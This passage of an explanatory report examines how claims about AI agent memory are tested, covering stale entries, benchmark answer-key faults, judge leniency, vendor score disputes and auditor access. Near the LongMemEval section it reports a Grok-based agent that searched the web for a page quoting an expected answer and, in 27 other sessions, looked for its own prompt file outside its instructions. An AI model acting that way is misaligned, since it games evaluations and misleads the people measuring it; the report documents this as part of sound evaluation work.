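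Typed provenance can detect only the connections that somebody recorded. If two engineers repeated a mistake from the same outdated wiki page and nobody recorded that they had read it, their messages would have different roots despite sharing a source. The evidence for the method is also limited. He and Yu tested their rules on 24 cases they wrote by hand. The rules released none of the 19 unsupported or otherwise unsafe statements and kept all five supported ones, while two simpler rules released 19 and 18 of the unsafe ones. The tests used structured data without a language model, so they don't show how often a real agent would assign the right role.

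### Checking whether an entry is still current

Provenance lets an agent discover that an entry is out of date, but only if it follows the link to the source. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* measures how often agents do this. An agent inherits six one-line entries about a business and may open the source records for two of them before deciding what to do. One entry reports that a targeted discount led to a loss of customers and forbids using it again. A later record withdraws that finding, but nobody has updated the entry. An agent that opens the entry's link receives both the original record and the withdrawal.

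In the main run, which used six models, agents opened the record behind the discount entry in 20 percent of episodes, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked two entries at random. When the experimenter deleted the prohibition from the entry, the rate rose to 67 percent, so agents seem to have treated an entry that stated a firm rule as settled.

When the rule had lapsed and agents chose their own records, 116 of 150 decisions fitted the outdated entry. All 32 agents that had opened the critical record followed the current one, compared with 2 of the 118 that had not. When the experimenter replaced one of each agent's two choices with the critical record, 145 of 150 decisions followed the current record. A repeat with new wording and a scenario about choosing a supplier gave similar results, and ten other models also improved greatly when they received the record.

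Models can therefore use a correction they see, but they often don't look for one. A developer who advertises that every entry links to its source has shown that the agent can check entries. To learn whether it does, an auditor needs a log of the links the agent opened.

In a related store, a simple instruction to prefer entries stating a limit on an action under consideration made agents follow the current record 89 percentage points more often. Showing the date of the latest record beside each entry did not clearly change what they opened. The scenarios made the forbidden action tempting and gave agents a tight budget. With four records instead of two, agents opened the critical one in 89 percent of episodes. The experiments don't measure how many entries in real products are stale.

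### Facts that depend on other facts

An entry can go stale without any message mentioning it. Suppose the payments agent has also stored that the nightly backup takes 20 minutes, which depends on the database, and that backups must go to server B if payments ever leaves MySQL. When payments moves to PostgreSQL, the backup server changes to B and the backup's duration becomes unknown.

*MEME* (Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) tests both situations. A stated rule determines the new value in "Cascade" questions but not in "Absence" questions, where the right answer is that the old value is now uncertain. The benchmark has 100 synthetic episodes about personal life or software projects, each with about 35,000 tokens of conversation. A system gets credit only if it answers correctly both before and after the change, so one that never stored the fact can't pass by saying it is unsure.

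Six memory systems averaged 62 percent on recalling a fixed fact word for word, but 3 percent on Cascade and 1 percent on Absence. Most had stored both the rule and the change. In four systems the search did not retrieve the change, and in the other two the model received it and still gave the old value.

These averages partly reflect the model all six systems used, gpt-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. When it read the entire conversation without a memory system, it scored 3 percent on Cascade and 4 percent on Absence. The standard prompt also asked for the value alone, which may have discouraged answers such as "uncertain". When the researchers instead told the model to find the rule, check whether its source had changed and then answer, a plain search over the stored text scored 34 and 41 percent in a smaller test. Because that prompt gives the model the method, the result shows where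 the failure occurs but is not a fix for it.

The best repair used Claude Opus 4.7 to maintain a single text file. When a change arrived, the model looked for entries that depended on it and rewrote them, so the next search found the new value directly. On 20 episodes, this reached 32 percent on Cascade and 59 percent on Absence, but cost about 70 times as much as having the small model maintain the same file. The system also became worse at recalling fixed facts and past values. The memory still accounted for much of the shortfall, because the same answering model scored 60 percent on Cascade and 81 percent on Absence when given only the relevant facts.

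An auditor should therefore check whether the agent replaced the changed entry and also ask about facts that depended on it.

### What an unchanged source establishes

When an entry describes a file, software can notice changes without a model. Gao (2026), in *Executable Code Knowledge*, attaches descriptions to selected functions, such as one that gives important customers 10 percent off orders above 100. For each function, the software stores hashes of four things: the source code, the description, the stated conditions and the tests that serve as evidence. It then applies these definitions:

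- A description is fresh if all four hashes match those from the last validation.
- It is "supported" if it names at least one test and every named test passes.
- It is valid if it is both.

Gao made 50 relevant changes to 17 such functions in three small Python libraries. The hash check detected all 50 and correctly ignored 17 edits elsewhere in the same files. A fixed set of written rules detected none of the changes, but it had no way to detect them, so the comparison is little help in judging the hash check.

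A matching hash shows that the text has not changed since the last validation, so a description that was wrong then is still wrong. Passing tests help, but a description can be "supported" in Gao's sense without the tests covering everything it claims. For example, a test with an order of 150 wouldn't reveal that the function also discounts an order of exactly 100. The behaviour can also change while the function stays the same, for instance if other code cancels the discount before the customer pays. Gao therefore says that passing tests don't prove a description true. The hash check can also raise a false alarm, because renaming a variable changes the hash even though the description is still correct.

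This method works badly for conversations. The hash of the engineer's message of 3 March will stay the same even if payments switches to another database. A freshness check on that entry would have to read something that changes when the database does, such as the configuration service.

### Sampling entries to estimate truth

An entry with a complete derivation and a recent source can still be false. Even a memory with perfect conditional reliability, in Goldman's sense, returns any falsehoods it received. To estimate how many entries are true, an auditor draws a random sample from the complete store and checks each sampled entry against evidence independent of the memory and its sources. For the database entry, that could mean connecting to the production service, since asking the engineer again would only repeat the original evidence. For "the customer prefers cautious changes", the customer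 may be the only authority.

Suppose the auditor checks 300 entries and finds no errors. If a proportion p of the store is false and the entries are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^300. Setting it to 5 percent gives

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is about 3. This is the rule of three. For n = 300 the 95 percent upper bound on the share of false entries is about 1 percent, which in a store of 10,000 leaves room for 100 of them. A single error in the sample would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent.

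A small sample can easily miss a rare result. *Memory Is a Derivation* required at least one of the 102 judgements in its pilot to be labelled "contradicted". The main study found that label in 0.7 percent of judgements. At that rate, a pilot of 102 judgements has a 49 percent chance of containing none.

Correlated entries weaken the bound, because one cause can produce many errors. If the extractor misunderstands a conversation, every entry from it may be wrong. Suppose the 300 entries come from 30 conversations, ten from each. A common approximation for the effective sample size is

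n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of entries per conversation and ρ measures how strongly errors cluster, from 0 for independent entries to 1 when all entries from a conversation are right or wrong together. With ρ = 0.2, the effective size is 300 / 2.8, or about 107, and the upper bound rises to 2.8 percent. With ρ = 1, the auditor has in effect checked 30 things, and the bound is 10 percent. Auditors can reduce the problem by taking one entry from each of many conversations.

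A biased sample is worse than a small one, because checking more entries doesn't correct the bias. Suppose 8,000 entries in the store are recent and all true, while 2,000 are old and one in ten of those is false. An auditor who samples only recent entries will never find an error, however many they check, although 200 entries, or 2 percent of the store, are false. The same can happen if the developer chooses the entries, or if the auditor samples only from entries the agent retrieved last week.

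The rule also assumes that the checker notices every error. If it detects only a fraction s of them, the bound rises to about 3/(n × s). Qwen stopped 23 percent of unsupported entries when used as a gate. If a checker of truth caught the same share of false entries, finding no errors in a sample of 300 would only show that the error rate is probably below about 4.3 percent.

### What HaluMem measures, and its latest results

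Researchers can avoid the work of finding out what is true by using invented facts. For HaluMem, Chen and colleagues scripted the lives of 20 fictional users, generated conversations from the scripts, and recorded 14,948 facts that a memory should contain. Human annotators checked over half of the sessions in the shorter dataset and rated 95.7 percent correct, so a difference of a few points between two systems may come from errors in the recorded facts. The facts also don't amount to 14,948 independent observations, because they come from only 20 users and one method of generation.

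HaluMem scores extraction, updating and answering separately, which shows where a system goes wrong. The table compares the systems in the original test with MOSAIC, a newer system whose scores come from its developers' own paper, *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026). All figures are for the shorter dataset.

| Stage | Original systems | MOSAIC |
|---|---|---|
| Facts captured | 15–74% | 84% |
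| Accuracy of stored entries | 32–62% | 72% |
| Updates made correctly | 5–62% | Lower than the best original system |
| Questions answered correctly | 35–67% | 73% |
| Questions answered wrongly | 15–30% | 10% |

MOSAIC left the remaining 17 percent of questions unanswered. On the longer dataset it made 83 percent of updates correctly, compared with 65 percent for MemOS, the best of the original systems. *TRUSTMEM* (2026), which trains a model to consolidate memory safely, reports weaker results for its system, which captured 57 percent of facts and missed 49 percent of updates on the shorter dataset. Memory systems have clearly improved on this benchmark, but many of MOSAIC's stored entries are still incorrect.

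More text can make a store more complete but less accurate. On the longer dataset, which adds irrelevant conversation, MemOS captured 82 percent of the facts instead of 74, but the accuracy of its entries fell from 60 to 44 percent. Mem0, another of the original systems, captured 3 percent of the facts instead of 43.

The accuracy of the final answers doesn't fully reflect how many facts a system failed to store. Memobase captured 15 percent of the facts on the shorter dataset but answered 35 percent of the questions correctly. One possible reason is that some questions are about things the user never mentioned. The right response to those is to decline, so a system with an empty memory would do well on them.

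Buyers also need to check what a developer means by "accuracy". HaluMem calculates accuracy over everything a system stored, but "target precision" only over the entries that match a fact worth storing. Memobase scores 32.29 percent on accuracy and 92.24 percent on target precision. A comparison in *NLPG* (2026) lists the 92.24 percent as "Memory Accuracy", which makes a store with many doubtful entries look reliable.

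The standard scores are also weak evidence of how long entries last, because each HaluMem question comes in the session that first makes it answerable. *Route to Remember* (2026) adds a test that repeats the questions 20 to 80 sessions later. A developer who claims long-term memory should report results from this kind of test too.

### OpenWiki's rise from 77 to 98 percent

OpenWiki, an open-source agent from the agent-software company LangChain, writes and updates documentation for a code repository. Francis (2026) reports in *Building Self-Correcting Memory in OpenWiki* that the share of claims that were supported in one of the agent's wikis rose from 77 to 98 percent, while the share that were stale fell from 17 to 0 percent.

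OpenWiki stores each claim, such as "Failed tasks are retried three times by default", with the lines of code that support it and a version of those lines. Before every update, ordinary software compares the stored version with the current code and flags claims whose lines have changed. When the agent reads a page with flagged claims, it rechecks them and either renews the evidence or corrects the text. Like Gao's check, this one misses changes made outside the cited lines. For example, if another file sets the scheduler to retry five times, the software doesn't flag the claim, even though it is no longer true.

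To test the feature, LangChain replayed a repository's history, updated the wiki at set checkpoints, and classified each claim against the code at that checkpoint. A claim was supported if the code confirmed it, stale if it had been accurate earlier, hallucinated if it had never been true, and unverified if the code wasn't enough to decide. Code is good evidence for claims of this kind, but Francis doesn't say whether a person or a model classified them, or how often the classifications were right.

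The well-known figures come from two checkpoints in a single run, chosen as an example. Francis says the evaluation followed each update. If so, 17 percent of the wiki's claims were still stale after OpenWiki had updated it once, and OpenWiki corrected them one checkpoint late. If the first measurement came before the update, any tool that rewrites outdated pages might show a similar recovery. Either way, the rise doesn't show what the claim-tracking feature contributed.

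Comparing the same history with and without the feature gives better evidence and shows a much smaller effect. With the feature, supported claims rose from 92.9 to 97.8 percent, and stale ones fell from 3.5 to 0.5 percent. Francis reports 2,000 claims in each condition and 80 stale ones without the feature, but that would be 4.0 percent, not 3.5. A total of about 2,280 would fit both the stale and the hallucinated counts, so the 2,000 may be rounded.

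LangChain discloses more about its judges in Hollon's *Evaluating OpenWiki with WikiBench*, where an agent answers questions about a fixed version of a repository. One model checks whether each expected fact appears in the answer, and another checks whether the pages that the agent read support it. Agents did much worse with only the wiki than with both the wiki and the source code. The test measures how useful the wiki is, so a wiki could score badly even if every sentence in it were correct.

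To confirm the 98 percent figure, an outsider would need the repository and its checkpoints, the wiki text at each checkpoint, every claim with its label, and the judge's identity and instructions. Someone who can read the code could then relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels or knowing which version of OpenWiki wrote each claim. The sample should include claims labelled "supported", since a lenient judge's mistakes would be among them. Several runs on different repositories would show whether the gain holds beyond one project. The outsider would also need the number of claims at each checkpoint, because OpenWiki could raise the supported share by deleting stale claims without replacing them.

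## What can be concluded without code, documents or traces?

An outsider would need the wiki texts and labels to recheck OpenWiki's figure. Customers of a hosted agent rarely have comparable material, but they can talk to the agent, read its developer's statements and look up its published scores. That is enough to settle some claims about memory. The rest stay unresolved but may be true, since a developer may have built what it advertises without publishing logs.

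### What a tester can learn by talking to an agent

Suppose a tester tells an agent on Monday that an invented warehouse has the door code 580314, then asks for the code in a new session on Friday. If the agent gives it, the information must have survived somewhere, because a guess would be right only about once in a million tries. One success is enough to support the claim that the agent can carry a fact from one session to another.

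Many such trials give an error rate. If the agent gets 12 of 200 invented facts wrong, the estimate is 6 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 3.5 to 10 percent. The estimate applies to facts of the same kind after the same amount of conversation. Accuracy can fall as the history grows, so a week of light use may not reveal the decline. Shao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable*, kept the evidence for each question fixed and added up to 400 irrelevant sessions around it. They counted a run as a success only if the agent answered correctly with at most two calls to its memory. With HippoRAG, a graph-based memory system, the success rate fell by 16 to 20 points, depending on the model.

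Talking to the agent can also refute a claim that contains "never" or "always". If the developer says the agent never forgets something a user asked it to keep, one failure refutes the claim, provided the tester has saved the conversation containing the request.

Answers are much less useful for working out why an agent failed. When Shao and colleagues tested the memory system Mem0 with their largest history, a small model stopped searching within the two permitted calls and gave a wrong answer in 85.6 percent of runs. A larger model from the same family kept searching past the limit in 83.6 percent. These failures need different repairs, and the researchers could tell them apart only because they had logged every call.

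### Two agents that give the same answers

Two hypothetical agents, N and T, give the same answers with the same frequency to every question a tester asks. Agent N extracts facts from each conversation, compares them with older ones, saves them as notes with links to their sources, and retrieves a few when it needs them. Agent T's harness only saves the transcript of every conversation and puts all the transcripts in the prompt each time.

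| Developer's claim | True of Agent N? | True of Agent T? |
|---|---|---|
| It can recall what a user said in an earlier session | Yes | Yes |
| It extracts facts and saves them as separate entries | Yes | No |
| It compares each new fact with older ones before saving it | Yes | No |
| It merges repeated facts | Yes | No |
| It links every entry to its source | Yes | No, because it has no entries |

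The tester's records are the same for both agents so, by Zhao's same-records lemma, the tester can support only the first claim and must leave the other four unresolved. Even a question designed to expose a missing contradiction check may not help. If a user said in March that payments used MySQL and in May that it used PostgreSQL, Agent T's model will see both messages and may well point out the change.

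Common benchmarks don't rule out Agent T either. LongMemEval-S, the standard version of LongMemEval, gives the agent about 115,000 tokens of conversation for each question. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) points out that most current models can read that much at once. Tanguturi (2026), in *ATANT v1.1*, likewise concludes that a model with a large enough context window (the amount of text it can read at once) can pass with no memory system. Tanguturi developed a competing test, but the argument depends only on the length of the conversations.

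Agent T would not necessarily do well. Penfield Labs cites figures from the software company Mastra in which GPT-4o answered 60.20 percent of LongMemEval-S questions correctly with the whole history in its prompt, and 84.23 percent with Mastra's memory system. The history nearly filled the model's context window. A good memory system can therefore help, but a high score alone doesn't show that the agent has one.

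A tester could try to tell the agents apart by making the history too long to fit in any prompt. Agent T would then have to drop something, although its developer could respond by adding a simple summary of the oldest messages. Speed is another clue. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) reports that the slowest 5 percent of answers took at least 17.1 seconds when the model read the whole conversation, and at least 1.4 seconds when it read retrieved memories. But faster hardware or a provider that caches repeated prompts could hide the difference, so a fast answer is only weak evidence of retrieval.

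### Deletion looks the same from outside

Suppose a user asks two other agents to forget the warehouse code. Agent E erases the message, the entry made from it, and every summary and backup that contains the code. Agent H keeps everything and adds a filter that stops the code from reaching the model. Both then say they don't know the code, however the user phrases the question.

The test can still refute a claim of deletion. If either agent later produces 580314 without being told it again, it must have kept a copy. Asking in several ways, and again after a few weeks, makes it more likely that a leftover summary will be detected. But "I don't know" answers, however many there are, don't support the claim that the code is gone. Agent H may be good enough for a user who only wants the agent to stop mentioning an old preference, but not for a user worried about a data breach, because a thief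 who copies the database bypasses the filter.

Updates have the same problem, and Mem0's software is a real example. According to *Memory Evaluation*, an undated page of the company's documentation, the software only adds facts. When information changes, it keeps both the old fact and the new one. Yet the company reports a score of 93.6 for this design on the "knowledge update" questions of LongMemEval. An earlier copy of the documentation, from June 2026, gave 96.2. Mem0 compared that score with 79.5 for its previous design, which did update and delete entries, so by the company's own figures the score rose after the software stopped doing so.

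This is not improper, because the benchmark tests whether the agent answers with the newer value, which it can do by preferring the later of two dated entries. Keeping the old value also lets the agent answer questions about the past. The company concedes that an old fact can still appear beside a newer one. The rule covers what happens when new information arrives, so the product could have a separate command for erasing facts. But a buyer who took "93.6 on knowledge update" to mean that the product replaces outdated facts would be wrong about what is in the database.

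### LoCoMo's answer key and its judge

Developers cite LoCoMo, a set of questions about ten long conversations, more than almost any other memory benchmark. Penfield Labs checked the answers to the 1,540 questions that most developers use and found 99 that were wrong or unsupported. One expected answer is "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the photo's caption describes a red sports car. The model name comes from a search term that the dataset's makers used to find the photo, and memory systems are never given that term. In another case, somebody says "last Saturday" on a Thursday, but the answer key gives Sunday's date. Another 24 questions attribute a statement to the wrong speaker.

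An agent that always gave the true answer would therefore lose 99 questions under exact scoring, and its score would be

(1,540 − 99) / 1,540 = 93.57 percent.

Most developers score answers by having a language model, often GPT-4o-mini, compare each one with the key. To test this judge, Penfield Labs wrote a wrong answer to every question, on the right topic but without the right details, and the judge accepted 62.81 percent of them. It rejected about 89 percent of answers with a wrong name or date. One of the people behind the audit also works on a memory project, but Penfield Labs has published all 99 errors and the scripts, so anyone can check them.

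The two faults together can distort a score considerably. Let e be the share of questions with a faulty key, a the agent's accuracy on the sound ones, w the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and g the share of faulty questions for which it gives credit. If the judge accepts every right answer to a sound question, then

score = (1 − e) × (a + (1 − a) × w) + e × g.

Suppose e = 0.064 and an agent is right on 80 percent of the sound questions. Suppose also that it gives true answers to the faulty ones and the judge treats these like any other wrong name or date, so g = 0.11. If the agent's own mistakes are specific, w is also 0.11 and it scores about 78 percent. If they are vague, w is 0.63 and it scores about 87 percent. The vague agent is right no more often than the specific one, but it scores nine or ten points higher. An agent tends to make vague mistakes when it finds the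 right conversation but not the detail in it.

#### Scores above the ceiling

Some developers claim more than 93.57 percent. Mem0's *LoCoMo, LongMemEval & BEAM Leaderboard* (2026) lists 94.7 for Zep and 96.1 for both ByteRover and ZeroMemory, which the companies reported themselves. It also lists a lower figure of 92.2 that ByteRover published elsewhere. Mem0 competes with these companies, and its own entry of 92.5 is also self-reported.

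A score of 96.1 percent on all 1,540 questions means 1,480 correct answers. Only 1,441 questions have a sound key, so the judge must have given credit on at least 39 of the 99 faulty ones. There are several ways this could happen:

- The judge may have been lenient.
- The agent may have made the same mistake as the key, for example by also resolving "last Saturday" to the Sunday.
- Its developers may have tuned it against the key until it reproduced the errors.
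- They may have corrected the key first, or left out some questions.
- Some of the 99 may be ambiguous, so that the key's answer is one reasonable reading.

The first three would make the score a poor measure of memory, and the last two might not. We can't tell from the score which of them applies. The developer could settle most of this by publishing the agent's answers to the 99 questions and the judge's verdicts on them. Until then, a score above the ceiling is good evidence that it didn't come only from true answers marked against the original key, but it isn't evidence of fraud. A score of 92 percent isn't more reliable just because it is below the ceiling, since the same lenient judge may have produced it.

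### The dispute between Mem0 and Zep

In 2025, Chhikara and colleagues, who developed Mem0, reported LoCoMo scores for their own system and several others, including its commercial rival Zep. In their tests, Mem0 scored 66.88 percent, or 68.44 percent with an added graph of entities and relationships, and Zep scored 65.99 percent. Putting the whole conversation in the prompt scored 72.90 percent, more than any memory system they tested. They argued that memory was still worth having because it was much faster and used far fewer tokens.

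Zep replied in *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* that Mem0 had set up Zep's product incorrectly. According to Zep, the test gave both speakers the role of the user, so the software treated them as one person. It also put the time of each message in the text instead of the dedicated field, and ran searches one after another instead of at the same time. The first two faults could plausibly lower accuracy, especially on questions about dates, while the third affects only speed. Zep scored itself at 75.14 percent using the set-up it considers correct.

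Zep had first claimed 84 percent, and its article now carries a correction that admits an error in the calculation. Hebb Mind's *LoCoMo*, a page by the makers of another memory system, reports that Mem0's side had recalculated the figure as 58.44 percent. Tanguturi quotes the rule that Mem0's co-founder applied, which excludes one of the benchmark's five question categories from both the number of correct answers and the total. The excluded category has 446 questions, nearly all without an expected answer. On the 1,540 questions in the other four categories, the gap between 84 and 58.44 percent is about 394 answers, so counting correct answers from the excluded category without adding its questions to the total could explain the whole gap.

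The table puts these figures next to later ones, including some from Memori Labs, which sells a competing product.

| Who reported the LoCoMo scores | Zep | Mem0 | Whole conversation in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0's paper, 2025 | 65.99 | 66.88, or 68.44 with a graph | 72.90 |
| Zep, before its correction | 84 | – | – |
| Mem0's recalculation of that claim | 58.44 | – | – |
| Zep, after its correction | 75.14 | – | – |
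| Memori Labs | 79.09 | 62.47 | 87.52 |
| Each company about itself, listed in 2026 | 94.7 | 92.5 | – |

The last column is the most useful for a reader without access to any of the software. It involves no memory system, yet the two testers' results differ by 14.6 points, so the difference must come from other parts of the test, such as the answering model, the prompts or the judge. A ten-point gap between two memory systems scored by different testers could have the same cause. Mem0's paper and Zep's reply both give margins below 0.2 points for the overall scores, but those margins come from repeated runs of one set-up and can't show whether the set-up was wrong.

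A result can also seem independently confirmed when it isn't. Mem0's leaderboard describes ByteRover's comparison, which lists 75.1 for Zep and 66.9 for Mem0, as a third-party test. Both scores match ones that Zep and Mem0 had already published, rounded to one decimal place, so ByteRover may have copied them.

Outsiders have also tried and failed to reproduce Mem0's scores. Tanguturi lists three public reports from May 2025 and January 2026, at least one of which concerned the company's hosted platform. Hebb Mind says that one of these users got a score of about 0.20. All three reports predate the design that Mem0 introduced in April 2026, so they don't bear directly on its figure of 92.5. Mem0 publishes the test framework for that figure but says that the scores come from its hosted platform, which includes optimisations missing from the open-source version. A lower score from the open-source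 code therefore doesn't settle whether the advertised figure is right. Somebody would have to repeat the test on the platform with the same settings.

### LongMemEval and leads of one question

In *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation*, Chanhnourack (2026) examined the LongMemEval-S scores of Archivist, a product he develops. For each of the 500 questions, software retrieves past sessions, a reader model answers from them, and GPT-4o marks the answer. With Claude Opus as the reader, two complete runs gave 479 and 475 correct answers. He then had GPT-4o mark the first run's answers again, and three verdicts changed, bringing the total to 478.

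The consultancy PwC had reported 478 for a system called Chronos. Archivist would have been one question ahead, level, or three behind, depending on which of these totals he chose to publish.

A change of judge can reverse the order of two set-ups. With GPT-6.1 Sol as the reader and GPT-4o as the judge, Archivist scored 474, five fewer than in the first Opus run. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same two sets of answers, the Sol run scored higher, 471 to 469. The reversal came entirely from the 30 questions where the right response is to decline to answer.

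The choice of reader can affect the score far more than the memory does. Given the same retrieved text, scores ranged from 93 with a small model to 479 with Opus. These readers also differed in their tools and other instructions, so the models may not account for the whole range. A developer who reports 95 percent for its "memory" has measured the memory and the reader together, and a buyer who uses another model may get a very different result.

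When two set-ups answer the same questions, only those that exactly one of them gets right can separate them. If there is no real difference, each such question is like a coin toss. With n of them, of which k went to the less successful set-up, the probability of a split at least that uneven is

p = 2 × (C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)) / 2^n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions from n. In the first runs with Opus and with Grok 4.6, another reader, 13 questions went to Opus and 10 to Grok. That gives p = 0.68, so the runs are no evidence that either is better. Comparing Archivist's full retrieval package with a simpler search that supplied at most ten sessions, both with Sol as the reader, gave 23 questions to the full package and 3 to the simpler search. Here p is about 0.0001. The package clearly helped on these questions, and 18 of the 23 gains came where the simpler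 search had missed some of the evidence. But Chanhnourack had used all 500 questions during development, so the result doesn't show that it would help on new ones.

Readers can't run this test on most published scores, because it requires each system's result on every question. The totals may also come from different tasks. One developer claims 481 of 500, but its files show that the agent received only the sessions containing the evidence, an average of 1.9 per question instead of 40 to 60. Mastra's advertised 94.87 percent is an average over question categories, while its system answered 468 of 500 questions correctly, or 93.6 percent.

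The transcripts also showed a problem that was not visible from the scores. In an experiment with Grok 4.6, the agent had working tools, and for one scored answer it searched the web and found a public page that quoted the expected answer. In another 27 scored sessions, it also looked outside its instructions, mostly for its own prompt file or in the tool's memory. Removing all 28 sessions didn't change the conclusion that this set-up did worse than a simpler one.

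Even Chanhnourack can't fully reconstruct his best result, because he did not keep the complete requests. Each request to Opus also carried about 60,000 characters of instructions and other text from his own computer. The transcripts show no tool calls. We don't know whether the extra text raised the score, and for those runs we probably never will.

### What ZenBrain's correction revealed

Comparisons by a competitor can contain unintentional errors. *ZenBrain* (Bering, 2026) describes a seven-layer memory architecture modelled on neuroscience and compares it with Mem0, Letta and A-Mem on LongMemEval-S. Bering published a corrected version in October 2026 after an audit of the first results.

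Two faults in his test software had lowered the competitors' scores. The code that connected Letta to the test failed on long passages, so Letta never received 59 of the 500 tasks. The software was also supposed to clear Mem0's store before each question, but it deleted at most 100 of roughly 494 facts, so 89.8 percent of what Mem0 retrieved came from other questions' conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the retrieved text from 0 to 1. ZenBrain had led with 0.504, against 0.450 for Letta and 0.370 for Mem0, but after the repairs Letta scored 0.517 and Mem0 0.523. In the more important test of final answers, the three were nearly equal: Letta got 48.4 percent right, ZenBrain 47.7 and Mem0 47.2. The same model answered 52.2 percent correctly when it read the entire history, though this took about 110 times as many input tokens per answer.

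The comparison also tested reduced versions of the systems it named. Bering ran Mem0 without having a model extract facts from the conversations, and switched off A-Mem's feature for revising its notes. The software tested as "ZenBrain" was a port of a scoring routine of about ninety lines, not the seven-layer system. On LoCoMo, it returned the same results as a plain similarity search once he removed two of its mechanisms. Bering says it remains open whether the full architecture behaves like the routine he measured.

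He deserves credit for disclosing this, but he could find the faults because he had the code and the logs. A reader of the original scores could not tell whether a competitor's system was weak or its connection was broken.

### What each claim needs

The scores discussed here leave important claims about memory untested. Mem0 notes on its own leaderboard that the public benchmarks barely measure which information a system stores, and that none of those it lists tests whether one user's data stays separate from another's under heavy use. The table lists the minimum evidence needed to support each common claim.

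| Claim | Minimum evidence | What would contradict it | What stays open even with full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It can remember across sessions" | One unguessable fact recalled in a new session | A complete search that finds no way to carry information over | How well it will recall other facts |
| "It recalls 95 percent of what you tell it" | Many trials with facts typical of the intended use | An error rate clearly above 5 percent | Accuracy with longer histories or later versions |
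| "It detects every contradiction" | A definition, a complete log of changes, and a flag for every conflicting pair | One conflicting pair without a flag | Conflicts that the definition excludes |
| "It keeps only verified facts" | A complete list of retrievable entries, with an independent record of each check | One retrievable entry that skipped the check | Whether the source used for checking was right |
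| "It learns from experience" | Repeated runs with real, altered and irrelevant entries | No effect of the content in tasks that depend on it | The effect on other kinds of task |
| "Its stored facts are 95 percent true" | A random sample from the whole store, checked against independent evidence | A share of true entries clearly below 95 percent | Entries that no independent evidence can settle |
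| "It deletes what you ask it to" | Code and storage logs for every copy, including summaries and backups, with a deadline | A copy that still exists after the deadline | Copies that somebody made outside the system |
| "Your data never affects other users" | Code that shows every route between accounts, and records that no data crossed | Another user's answers that change with your data | Routes that nobody thought to examine |
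| "It scores 92 percent on LoCoMo" | Every answer and verdict, the key, the models, the prompts and the settings | A recount of the verdicts that gives another total | Whether the benchmark resembles the buyer's work |

A tester limited to using the product can verify only the claims in the first two rows, and perhaps the fifth if the developer lets customers edit entries. The tester might disprove several of the other claims by finding a counterexample, but could never establish them.

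### The case for deeper access, and the replies to it

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued that rigorous audits need more than black-box access, which only lets an auditor send inputs and read outputs. They argued that black-box tests can mislead, don't let auditors study parts of a system separately, and offer little help in fixing a failure. White-box access adds the model's internals, such as its weights. What they call outside-the-box access covers code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results. They also wanted auditors to state what access they had, because readers can't interpret the results without knowing it.

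Their paper was mainly about models. For memory, outside-the-box access matters more than access to the weights, because the entries and the software that handles them are outside the model. Nian and colleagues and Zhao extended the argument to agents in 2026. But an auditor's access to the developer's files is not always enough, because those records can be false or incomplete, as Dai and colleagues showed.

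Access can also be partial. Chanhnourack released the text that Archivist retrieved, the readers' answers and the judge's verdicts, but withheld the retrieval code. Outsiders can recompute his totals, regrade the answers or give the retrieved text to another model, but they can't check how the software chose that text or test the software on new questions.

A trial of an agent's behaviour can be enough for a buyer who would notice the errors, if the trial resembles the intended use. A company that wants an assistant to remember its customers' preferences can test it on its own conversations, count the mistakes and compare prices. If Agents N and T do equally well, the company has little reason to care which one it buys. A trial is not enough to check deletion or separation between users, where harm may go unnoticed until a breach. Its results also become less reliable over time, because it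 covers only a few weeks of history and the developer can change the software afterwards.

Developers object that code and logs contain trade secrets and private conversations. Casper and colleagues answered that auditors could work under confidentiality agreements, on secured premises or through restricted interfaces, so that nothing sensitive leaves the developer's control. Under these arrangements, an auditor of a memory subsystem could search the code for unchecked writes and sample entries, then publish only the verdicts.

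Readers must then trust the auditor, whom the developer may be paying and may be able to silence. For its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received the model's reasoning traces and other internal information from OpenAI under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR disclosed this arrangement in the report, so readers can take it into account, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

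After a confidential audit of an agent's memory, the auditor could disclose the exact claim, the software version, the period covered, which records they read and who wrote them, what the developer refused to show, and who approved the text, all without exposing any secrets. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether "we found no unverified entries" is based on a complete change log or on a week of talking to the agent.
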